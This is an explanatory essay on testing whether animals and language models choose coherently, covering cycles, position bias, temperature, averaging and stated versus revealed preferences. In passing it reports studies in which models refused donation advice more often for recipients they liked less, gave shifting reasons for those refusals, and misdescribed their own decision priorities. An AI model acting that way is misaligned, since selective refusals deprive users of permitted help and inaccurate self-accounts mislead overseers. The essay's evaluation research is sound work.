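Even an animal with constant hunger and perfect knowledge can do well by choosing in a cycle. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), part of a line of work by Houston, McNamara and others, shows that an animal maximising its rate of food gain can violate transitivity because a food may disappear soon or a better one may come back. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* explains that, for some values and probabilities, the best policy is to prefer B to A, C to B and A to C.

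A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a bird visits a clearing for ten minutes and always finds two of these three foods:

| Food | Gone after | Time to eat | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 2 |
| Berries | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Nut | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 |

- With the beetle and the berries, it should start on the beetle, because the berries will still be there in four minutes. If it starts on the berries, the beetle escapes.
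- With the berries and the nut, it should start on the berries and then eat the nut. If it starts on the nut, the berries will be gone.
- With the nut and the beetle, it can eat only one, so it should take the nut.

The bird chooses beetle over berries, berries over nut, and nut over beetle, and gets the most energy possible each time. The cycle disappears if we describe the options as whole meals, since the bird always picks the meal with more energy. Unlike Herb's redescription of his shares, this one lets us make a new prediction. If the tester removes the other food as soon as the bird picks one, the bird should rank the nut first, the beetle second and the berries last.

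Many laboratory tasks remove the option the animal didn't choose, as when the starlings' keys went dark. But an animal may still use habits that worked in the wild, where the other food often stays for a while. A cycle in foraging choices is therefore weak evidence of conflicting goals until the tester has checked what the animal could expect to happen next. This doesn't show that Shafir's bees or Waite's jays were maximising food.

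### Individuals, groups and colonies

In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017), male flies chose between females from ten inbred lines. The lines make 45 pairs and 120 triples, and 10 to 20 males chose in each pair. For one strain of males, 95% of the triples fitted a ranking in each of two rounds, and for another strain 99% did.

Each male chose only once, so no fly could have contradicted itself. The resulting cycle rates of 5% and 1% describe majorities in a population. Arbuthnott and colleagues argue that such similar results from unrelated strains make it unlikely that pooling distorted them. That is reasonable, but pooling can hide a great deal. Suppose ten bees each choose among flowers A, B and C:

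| Bees | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | A | B | C |
| Four | B | C | A |
| Two | A | B | A |
| Majority, 6 to 4 | A | B | A |

Eight of the ten bees have cyclic preferences, yet the majorities fit the ranking A, B, C perfectly.

The flies' score also depends on the females. Males mated more often with females from lines that accepted a mate quickly, and correcting for this lowered the share of consistent triples from 95% to 88%. But the males do seem to have preferences of their own. When the researchers used decapitated females, which could not respond, males tended towards the expected line in four of five pairs.

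Strong stochastic transitivity failed in 43 to 53% of triples for most groups of males. With so few males per pair, these failures are weak evidence of incoherence. If all three true probabilities in a triple were equal, sampling noise alone would make strong stochastic transitivity fail in up to two-thirds of cases.

Small numbers of animals create a similar problem. If four animals each choose at random between every pair in one triple, there is a 32% chance that none of them cycles. With two monkeys, the chance is 56%. Repeating the choices with each animal makes it easier to tell a preference from luck, but it doesn't show how common that preference is in the species.

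Experiments on ants can test a whole colony or a single ant. Sasaki and Pratt reported in 2011 that ant colonies chose more consistently than their individual members. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* likewise notes that, in some situations, adding the kind of option that changes a slime mould's choice does not affect a *Temnothorax* ant colony's choice of a new nest.

Voting is one way this could happen. If each ant picks the better of any two nests 60% of the time, its cycle rate is 24%. If 101 such ants choose independently and the majority decides, the colony picks the better nest about 98% of the time and has a cycle rate of about 2%. Real ants influence each other, however. A nest that already has more ants can attract still more, and this positive feedback can turn a small lead into a firm decision or lock in an early mistake. And if the ants had different rankings,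 their majority votes could cycle like those of the company's three departments. An individual ant's score therefore can't be used as an estimate of its colony's, or vice versa.

### Questions to ask of an animal result

- Did each animal make all the choices that could contradict one another? If not, the score describes a group.
- Did the options differ in one attribute or several? Compare species only on tasks of the same kind.
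- How much had each animal eaten before each choice? Look for equal intake, or a test in which intake alone varies.
- Where did the animal learn about each option, and how much practice did it have?
- Could the rejected option stay, vanish or return? If so, the animal may have been choosing a sequence of meals.
- Would a random chooser, or one following a simple movement rule, pass the same test?
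- How many animals took part, and does the paper give a score for each?
- Could anyone else have affected the choice, such as a potential mate or the rest of a colony?

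## How wording, option order and sampling affect language-model tests

Anyone testing a language model has to decide how to word each question, which option to list first, how much randomness to allow, and whether the model may reason before it answers. Each of these choices can change the score.

A setting such as wording affects the score differently depending on whether the tester holds it fixed, varies it at random or averages over it. Suppose a model ranks leek soup over tomato and tomato over pea under one wording, and the reverse under another. Its choices contain no cycles if the tester uses only one of the wordings. If the tester picks a wording at random for each pair, each choice is equally likely to go either way, and the expected cycle rate is 25%. If the tester asks about every pair in both wordings and averages the results, every pair splits evenly and the model appears indifferent.

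| Setting | How it can move the score | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Adds cycles if it varies between pairs | Score each wording separately and compare the rankings |
| Order and labels | Random order adds cycles; a fixed order or averaging can hide them | Show every pair in both orders, then change the labels |
| Temperature | Raising it moves choices towards even splits | Repeat the test at several temperatures |
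| First-token probabilities or sampled answers | Small samples add noise; the first token may not match the full answer | Use both methods on the same pairs |
| Reasoning | Can make the model apply one rule more steadily, or reach more varied conclusions | Run the test with reasoning on and off |
| Refusals and neutral answers | Dropping them may remove the hardest pairs; forbidding them turns ties into guesses | Count them for each pair and rescore with them as ties |
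| System prompt or persona | Can sharpen a ranking or replace it | Score each persona separately |

### Wording, order and labels

In *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models Tversky's gambles and similar ones in six formats. They wrote the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as 5.00, 5.00 dollars or $5.00. They scored each format separately, so a change of format couldn't create a violation of transitivity. They found only 11 clear violations, all in versions that Meta had trained further for chat. But they combined the answers from both orders of each pair before testing for violations, so some results may have passed because of position bias.

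Position bias matters most when the options are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey. We can see why from the model in *DIAL* (2026), which adds an order term b to the Bradley-Terry formula. If s is the logarithm of an option's strength and x comes first,

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y) + b)).

If y comes first, b changes sign. With b = 1, the same bias has very different effects on a close pair and a distant one:

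| Chance of choosing x without bias | x listed first | x listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 31% | 54% |
| 95% | 98% | 87% | 93% |

Changing the order changes the majority choice in the close pair but not in the distant one. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) proposes measuring instability as the gap between the highest and lowest probability across positions. Here, that gap is 46 percentage points for the close pair and 11 for the distant one.

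A tester can estimate the order bias b only if option scores alone couldn't explain the answers equally well. If she asks only "leek or pea?" and "pea or tomato?", a model that favours whichever soup is listed first looks the same as one that prefers leek to pea and pea to tomato by equal amounts. Asking about either pair in both orders is enough to tell the two models apart.

Labels can affect a model's choices separately from the order of the options, since a model might favour the number 1 wherever it appears. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested for this by numbering a long list of options in reverse. The models still favoured options near the top, so the order seems to have mattered more than the numbers.

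### Temperature and first-token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the temperature setting controls how closely its random choice follows those probabilities. If a model picks an option with probability p at temperature 1 and answers with a single token, its probability at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

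The table gives cycle rates for two models that make their usual choice 70% of the time at temperature 1. One model's usual choices fit a ranking, and the other's form a cycle.

| Temperature | Usual choices fit a ranking | Usual choices form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 28% |
| 1 | 21% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 61% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature exaggerates any pattern in a model's most frequent choices. At zero, the model gives the same answer by design each time a question is repeated, so its agreement across repeats can't be compared with a person's.

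For a one-token answer, the tester can skip sampling and read the model's probabilities directly. This gives exact values from a single question, but only before the model reasons, and only if the developer makes the probabilities available. Research has found that first-token probabilities often don't match the answers models give in full text.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains that the way a language model picks a token from a fixed prompt is mathematically equivalent to a standard random utility model. A good fit within one prompt is therefore little evidence of coherence. Testing for coherence requires checking whether the same utilities still predict the language model's choices when the prompt or the set of options changes.

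### Reasoning, roles and answer formats

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave stable answers about cultural values. They took 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered and either reversed the answer scale or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A researcher could therefore mistake the effect of a reversed scale for a cultural difference.

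They also had the models rate 600 pairs of cover letters, each pair written to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models to give reasons before rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. So did telling the model it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Some of that change may be sensible, since an applicant and a manager could want different things from a letter.

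These results show that the models' choices are unstable, but not that they form cycles under any one format. Khan and colleagues also accept that values may be stable in narrower circumstances. They found that GPT-4o favoured saving lives in some countries over others when it had to choose, but picked "no preference" for every pair of countries when they offered that option.

Chawla and colleagues discarded answers that named neither option. If a model refuses mostly on the hardest dilemmas, discarding those refusals will make it look more consistent than it is.

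### Five models and seven moral principles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues examined the effect of option order. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026, with reasoning switched off. Each question described two acts that violated different moral principles and asked which was worse. The acts included a boy setting traps for stray cats and a US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

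The seven principles were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers took acts from an existing collection and sorted them into six blocks by severity, with one act per principle in each block. The seven acts in a block make 21 pairs. Showing each block in both orders gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all. The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" from the first token at temperature 1, then checked each set against three standards.

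| Model | One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time in every pair | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of majority choices fit a ranking, so coin-flippers would be unlikely to pass even one of the 60 sets. The first column may look poor because a single cycle is enough to fail a set. The published results list 39 cycles among the 2,100 triples in the 60 sets, or about 1.9%, which isn't far above the rates below 1% that Mazeika and colleagues reported for large models.

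Reversing the order of the acts changed the ranking, or the list of cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was stable in three of its six blocks, DeepSeek in one and the other three models in none. The change could be large. In the fifth block, Gemini ranked a man whipping his pony as the worst act and a coach celebrating with the opposing team as the least bad, but when the order was reversed, the two acts swapped places. Between the two rankings, its choice flipped in 20 of the 21 pairs, so in those pairs it favoured the same number whichever act the number stood for.

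Both of Gemini's rankings are free of cycles, so a tester who used only one order would miss the problem.

### What averaging can create

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. With these averages, four of the five models, all but Llama 4, fitted both a single ranking at the 50% standard and a mixture of rankings. The four rankings were very similar, with physical care always first and loyalty always last. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages even though none of its 12 sets had passed.

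The example below shows how this can happen. The majority choices form a cycle in each order, but the two cycles run in opposite directions.

| | P(x,y) | P(y,z) | P(x,z) | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Cycle |
| Second order | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Opposite cycle |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 | Ranking x, y, z |

The averages also fit a mixture of rankings, although neither order does on its own, so averaging can create such a fit. It can't destroy one if every set fits a mixture, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. Averaging can either create or destroy a fit to a single ranking. For example, two sets with different rankings can average to a cycle.

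Wasson and colleagues write that the average rankings matched none of the individual sets. This is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but their results show GPT-5.2's average ranking in both orders of its fourth block. Averaging seems to have created less artificial structure for GPT-5.2 than for the other models.

Some of the variation between blocks may also be reasonable, because the acts differ. In the third block, people had rated a marathon runner's shortcut at 3.4 on a five-point scale of wrongness, and an employee's jokes about his company at 2.0. The disloyal acts were milder than the physically harmful ones in every block, which could explain why loyalty came last. The changes with order are harder to justify because the acts stayed the same.

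Averaging over orders is still useful for removing a constant position bias, as in the close pair with b = 1, but the tester should first report each order separately.

### Why the evidence on mixtures conflicts

Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, whereas Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predicted models' choices better than one. The two studies used different standards. Wasson and colleagues required the probabilities to fit a mixture exactly, a test the 90–90–60 chooser would fail even though her majority choices fit a ranking. Chawla and colleagues compared predictions, and a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting the probabilities exactly.

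They also fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over wordings and option orders. Gemini gave two opposite rankings of the fifth block, depending on the option order, and pooling them would make it look as if Gemini switched between them at random. Their separate checks for each wording and order tested only the single ranking, so they don't show how many of the extra rankings came from pooling.

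No model appears in both studies. Chawla and colleagues sampled answers from fairly small open-weight models, and let the reasoning models reason before answering. Wasson and colleagues read first-token probabilities from widely used models with reasoning turned off. The tasks also differed, with 50 items in one study and seven acts at a time in the other. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to run both analyses on the same models, one order at a time.

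### People are sensitive to format too

People's moral judgments also shift with wording and order, and Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether models are more sensitive to these changes than people are. In an experiment where participants chose songs from 48 positions on a screen, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found stronger position bias in people than in AI agents.

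Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality test that 20,993 people had taken. The test includes opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both. Half the difference between the average answers to the two kinds of statement therefore measures the trait, and the mean of those two averages, minus the midpoint of the scale, measures the response bias.

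This bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people. The share would also be high if training had made the models' traits alike, so it doesn't show that bias determines most of any one model's answers. Proprietary models had less bias than open ones. Their bias matched the median person's on two of the five traits but was about twice as large on two others. If a coherence test is sensitive to this bias, scores could rise with capability just because the bias falls.

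Memory makes it harder to compare people with models, because a person who remembers choosing leek soup may choose it again to seem consistent, or may gradually tire of it. Testers can match the person's experience more closely by asking the model all the questions in one conversation, in the order the person saw them, instead of starting a new conversation for each question. This made little difference to the main pattern that Meyer and colleagues found, but the small models in the budget experiment by Wang, Yao and colleagues became much less consistent when they saw all 25 questions at once.

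### What counts as one model

A score for "GPT-5.2" could describe its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the weights with a particular persona, or a single conversation. Suppose a model ranks safety over speed when it plays a nurse, and speed over safety when it plays a courier. The model's preferences are unstable if we treat the weights as one individual, but if we treat each persona as a separate individual, each is consistent and they simply disagree, as two people might.

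A conversation is perhaps most like a person on one day, because earlier answers can influence later ones, but the next conversation may start with no trace of it. Some evidence also supports treating the weights as an individual. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated questionnaires gave profiles with stable information specific to each model, although matching a model's profiles across languages was harder.

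The tester should choose the unit that the claim is about. A hospital that wants a consistent assistant needs scores for the weights together with its own system prompt. The worry that a model pursues one goal wherever it runs is about the weights, so the tester should vary the personas and conversations. She should compare a single conversation with one person's session, and the weights with the same person across many days and roles. Pooling many people's answers would bring back the problem of the colony and the crowd. She should also record the exact model version, since a developer may update a model without changing its name.

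### Tests that models may have read

Song and his colleagues used gambles that Tversky published in 1969, and the public text used to train models may include both the gambles and the long debate about them. A model trained on this text might cycle less often because it recognises the test, or more often because it copies the cycles that Tversky's students produced. Harbaugh's economists also recognised their test, which gave them an advantage over ordinary participants, and they chose bundles that they knew would satisfy GARP.

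There is little direct evidence of this effect on coherence scores. Meyer and colleagues found more response bias on risk tests than on personality tests, and suggest this may be because training data contains more material about personality tests. But the two kinds of test also differ in other ways.

A tester can check whether a model has learned something from a published test by writing new options with the same structure and spacing. For gambles, she could change the prizes and chances while keeping the steps between them equally hard to judge. If the model is consistent on the published set but not on the new one, it has probably learned something about the test itself. She should keep the new set unpublished, or later models may learn it too.

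## Comparing stated and revealed preferences

A starling that pecks a key gets the food the key stands for, but a language model that picks a kayak over a sum of money gets neither. Although a tester can calculate a cycle rate from either set of choices, only the starling's choices show revealed preferences, because the starling faces the consequences. The model's are stated preferences, since it chose between descriptions.

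Animals can only reveal preferences through their choices, while people can also state them. Choi and colleagues paid their Dutch participants for one of their 25 decisions, whereas May's students chose among hypothetical marriage partners. Models have mostly given stated preferences. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, never received the meat and tomatoes it chose. Comparing a model's score with a starling's therefore usually means comparing stated preferences with revealed ones.

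### What counts as revealed

A tester doesn't have to deliver everything the chooser picks, as long as the chooser expects a consequence and cares about it. A hungry starling clearly does both, but it is much less clear what a language model could expect or care about.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) call a preference "stated" if a model gives it in answer to a general question, and "revealed" if it shows in the model's choice in a concrete scenario. They wrote 23 general questions, ten paraphrases of each, and several scenarios to go with each question. GPT-4.1, for instance, agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In charge of an imaginary car about to hit five pedestrians, it chose to swerve when that would hit one other person, but not when it would hit two.

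The study measured the gap between the share of paraphrases in which a model endorsed a principle and the share of scenarios in which it followed that principle. A model that endorses a principle in 90% of paraphrases and follows it in 50% of scenarios has a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

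Some of this gap comes from mismatched questions. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five hasn't agreed to sacrifice two. Another question was whether people in general put looks before money when choosing a partner, so the answer needn't reflect the model's own tastes. GPT said they do. When told it was Peter, it then chose the better-looking woman, but when told it was Kate and given options with the same looks and incomes, it chose the richer man. That change is harder to attribute to the questions, and when GPT had to justify Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and never mentioned the switch from a man to a woman.

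Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the choices Gu and colleagues call revealed have no consequences. The car was hypothetical, and the model had no good reason to think it was real. This seems right, so the comparison is between two kinds of stated preference, one general and one specific.

The objection may matter less for a model than for a person, though. Saying you would swerve is very different from turning a steering wheel, whereas a model that controls a car through text would swerve by writing the same letter in the test and on the road. Its hypothetical choices may predict its real ones very well if it can't tell the two situations apart, but Wang and colleagues note that recent models often recognise when they are being tested.

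Wang and colleagues' own solution is to make the model do the task it picks. They compare this to paying people in an experiment, except that the stake is the work itself. But the work may not matter to the model, which doesn't get tired or hungry. Nothing that happens after the conversation reaches it either, unless someone puts it into a later one. Wang and colleagues avoid this issue by using "preference" only for a disposition to choose one thing over another, which requires no feelings. But a hypothetical choice also shows such a disposition, so real consequences improve on it only if they affect what the model picks.

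A tester could check whether a model's stated preferences match its revealed ones by giving it the same pairs of tasks twice, once when it has to do the task it picks and once when it doesn't. If its choices stay the same, asking the model what it prefers is enough for that kind of task. If they change, having to do the task affects the choice, though the tester still wouldn't know why.

### When people have to pay

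Economists have long compared people's stated and revealed preferences by asking what they would pay for something, then making the same people or others actually pay. They call the difference hypothetical bias. List and Gallet's 2001 meta-analysis found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. In 2005, Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that used the same method for hypothetical and real payments. The median overstatement was only 35%, and a few very large ones pulled the average up.

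These figures concern amounts, whereas coherence depends on how people rank options. If a shopper says she would pay £30 for a museum pass and £15 for a scarf, but really pays £10 and £5, she has overstated both amounts threefold and her ranking is the same. If she says she would pay £30 to protect a wood and £27 for a coat, but really pays £10 and £20, her two rankings disagree, though each is consistent on its own. So we can't infer from hypothetical bias whether people choose more or less coherently when the stakes are real. Testing that would require cycle rates from the same people, choosing among the same options, with and without consequences.

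People also behave differently from how they describe themselves in general terms. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly, even in humans. What people say they intend to do in a particular case predicts it substantially better. A model that endorses fairness in general but makes an unfair choice in one scenario may be no less coherent than most people.

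### Whether the model may decline to choose

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between a model's general values and its specific choices depends heavily on whether the model can give a neutral answer. The study tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Each model first picked the more important value in many pairs, then chose between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas that set such values against each other. Gu and colleagues compared the same two kinds of stated preference, although both studies call the second kind revealed.

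Each set of answers produced a ranking of the 16 values, and Mahajan and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relation. They did this three times, changing only where the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends". They discarded these neutral answers before ranking the values.

| Where neutral answers were possible | Correlation between the two rankings | How that correlation varies with capability, 16 models |
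|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Differs widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| In the questions about values only | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| In the dilemmas as well | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

The second row improves because the model can decline to choose. Otherwise, a model with no preference between privacy and respect has to guess, and the guess moves both values in the ranking arbitrarily. When the model can also decline in the dilemmas, too few decisive answers may remain to rank the values. A model that answers neutrally 98% of the time gives only 60 decisive answers out of 3,000 with which to rank 16 values.

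The 0.2 and the 0.7 for the same Llama model are both correct, but they measure different things. The first covers all the answers the model gives when it has to choose, and the second covers only the values it ranks without being forced to. The third result shows that many models don't commit to a ranking unless they have to. It doesn't show that they contradict themselves, since a model that answers "depends" every time is consistent.

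The link with capability in the second row is also fragile. It is a rank correlation, and the ordinary correlation for the same 16 models is 0.42 (p = 0.11). A researcher could support the claim that stated values guide the choices of more capable models by reporting only the second row, or cast doubt on it by reporting only one of the other two.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own ranking of values into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. The stated and revealed rankings moved closer together for a few models but further apart for many, including all the Claude models. If a model's stated ranking described what guided its choices, reminding the model of that ranking shouldn't make its choices match it less closely. However, the models may have applied the list badly because they had 16 values to weigh.

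### Twenty models that had to do the work

Wang and colleagues gave 20 models from ten companies three kinds of choice and randomised the order of the options. In the first, a model chose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures, and then did the version it chose. In the second, it chose which of two questions to answer, and answered it. In the third, it chose between two tasks from different industries and began work on one.

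The first experiment gives some reason to think that the work itself affects the choice. Models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. At the same length of output, they usually chose the short version more often for dull tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing crossword clues. Saving effort can't fully explain the difference, because effort as Wang and colleagues measured it, in tokens, was the same. But a model may also have learned from human writing that people avoid dull jobs, and it would then make the same choices even if it never had to do the work.

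For the second experiment, the researchers took 180 real questions from Quora in nine categories and added a tenth category of 20 questions based on what models write when they can write anything. They divided the 200 questions into 20 groups of ten, with one question from each category, and every model chose between the two questions in each of the 45 possible pairs in a group. This gave 2,400 triples in which a cycle could occur. They compared the share of triples that formed cycles with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability and ranged from 12 to 57 for these models.

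More capable models produced fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67 (p < 0.01), and it was between −0.64 and −0.82 for six other measures of capability, including release date. This extends the main finding of Mazeika and colleagues to choices that the models had to act on, and is probably the best evidence so far that the finding doesn't depend on the options being purely hypothetical.

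However, position bias accounts for part of it. The cycle counts use the models' raw choices, so they include cycles caused by this bias. The bias was extreme in some models, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two equally attractive occupational tasks by 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models that would pick their favoured position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive.

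| Choices | Models | Correlation of cycles with capability | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, all models | 20 | −0.67 (p < 0.01) | −0.65 (p < 0.01) |
| Questions, without strong position bias | 14 | −0.60 (p = 0.02) | −0.43 (p = 0.13) |
| Occupational tasks, without strong position bias | 13 | −0.25 (p = 0.42) | −0.22 (p = 0.48) |

For the occupational tasks, the correlation with the six other capability measures was between −0.41 and −0.63 before the researchers removed any models. Most of the models they removed were weak, so much of the original trend may come from weak models that responded more to the order of the tasks than to the tasks themselves. But 13 models are too few to tell, because a correlation of −0.25 in a group that small is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.70 and 0.35.

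Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from conflicting preferences. That is reasonable for claims about how a model will behave when given a choice, but less so for claims about its preferences, because if a model always takes the first option, its choices don't show which questions it prefers.

Here too, the effects of reasoning and capability are hard to separate, because most of the stronger models reason before they answer. The models that could reason had much less position bias. On the occupational tasks, their average bias was equivalent to picking the favoured position about 64% of the time between equal options, compared with about 92% for the other models. The trend could partly result from models considering both options before answering.

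The occupational choices are also only partly revealed preferences. To save money, Wang and colleagues stopped each answer after 300 tokens, so no model finished its task. They argue that this couldn't affect the choice, because the models didn't know they would be stopped. That argument holds only as long as the models don't know, as it would in an economics experiment that promised participants payment and then withheld it.

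### Predicting advice, refusals and diagnoses

A model's stated preference would be useful even if nothing real depended on it, provided it predicted what the model does elsewhere. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, using five leading models and 72 possible donation recipients. They kept reasoning to a minimum and asked about preferences and behaviour in separate conversations.

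The models' preferences were consistent. The rankings from their paired choices correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the rankings they gave when asked directly to rank 36 of the recipients. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give to, the models' advice closely followed their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models had to divide $100,000 among the 36 recipients, the amounts correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91.

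The first result is less impressive than it looks, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The refusals are more informative. All five models refused more often when the pair included recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences. Three of the models also nearly always explained refusals for their most preferred recipients by saying that giving is a personal decision, but gave that reason in only 51 to 61% of refusals for their least preferred recipients, where they often appealed to neutrality instead.

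The models' preferences had little effect on how well they worked. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear pattern. The differences were below one percentage point. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that involved searching the web or breaking into practice computer systems. However, they compared only ten recipients per model on these tasks and warn that they could have missed a small effect.

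In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared what models say about their priorities with the priorities their decisions imply. They gave models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain illness. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

Suppose a model treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring as half as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of illness is p, the expected losses are 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The model should rule the illness out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues estimated the losses that best fitted the models' probabilities and decisions. They also asked each model what losses it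 would use, in general and for particular cases.

| Model | Decisions that its general self-report predicts | Decisions that its case-by-case self-report predicts | Decisions that the inferred costs predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

Choosing at random among the three options would match a third of a model's decisions, so GPT-5 with minimal reasoning described itself less accurately than chance. The inferred costs had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit these decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, which made their decisions easy to predict. For Llama, the inferred costs predicted decisions hardly better than its own account of each case did.

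By the definition used here, these decisions are closer to stated preferences, since the model loses nothing when a patient goes untreated. But they are much closer to its everyday work than a question about its values is, and a hospital would care more about them. The priorities they imply weren't stable either. When Yamin and colleagues added each model's own earlier estimate of the probability of illness to the prompt, the models deferred less, as though deferring now had a higher cost. The models also looked far more coherent, since the inferred costs then matched between 85 and 100% of their decisions.

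Results from games are similar. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to predict how models would play the last round of several games, using preferences fitted to their earlier answers. Because no rounds follow the last one, planning ahead can't explain a mismatch between the predictions and the models' play. The predictions were most clearly and consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. Errors about its partner's money varied with the game and the model.

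### Offering a model what it prefers

An animal will usually work harder for a food it likes better, so testers can check a rat's preference by counting how often it will press a lever for each food. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for something similar in seven language models. They had the models choose between outcomes in four areas: religions, animal species, nationalities and government policies. In the first three, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved. Zhou and Ackerman fitted the same kind of utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used, and it predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 fits.

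They then entered the models in an imaginary competition to write an essay, a grant summary, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. One version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing what the sponsor had promised. There were 8,400 comparisons.

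The same judges compared work written under three other pairs of prompts.

| Prompt expected to change the work | Comparison prompt | How often the first won |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model prefers | Promises one it likes less | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model world-class at the task | Calls it skilled | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

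Promising models the outcome they preferred clearly helped in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, while direct urging helped in 25. Even the promise of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no prize. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't increase the effect, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote an essay.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is no evidence that its outcomes motivate the model. The conclusion looks sound for these tasks, though the urging result supports it less than it seems to. Developers train models to follow instructions, so the urging result shows that the work could improve and that the judges would notice, but not that any promised reward could improve it. The harmful outcomes are a better control, because only the promised consequence changed and the work got worse. But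 the researchers picked harmful causes that models had probably learned to refuse during training, so the drop may come from that training rather than from the preferences in the utility model.

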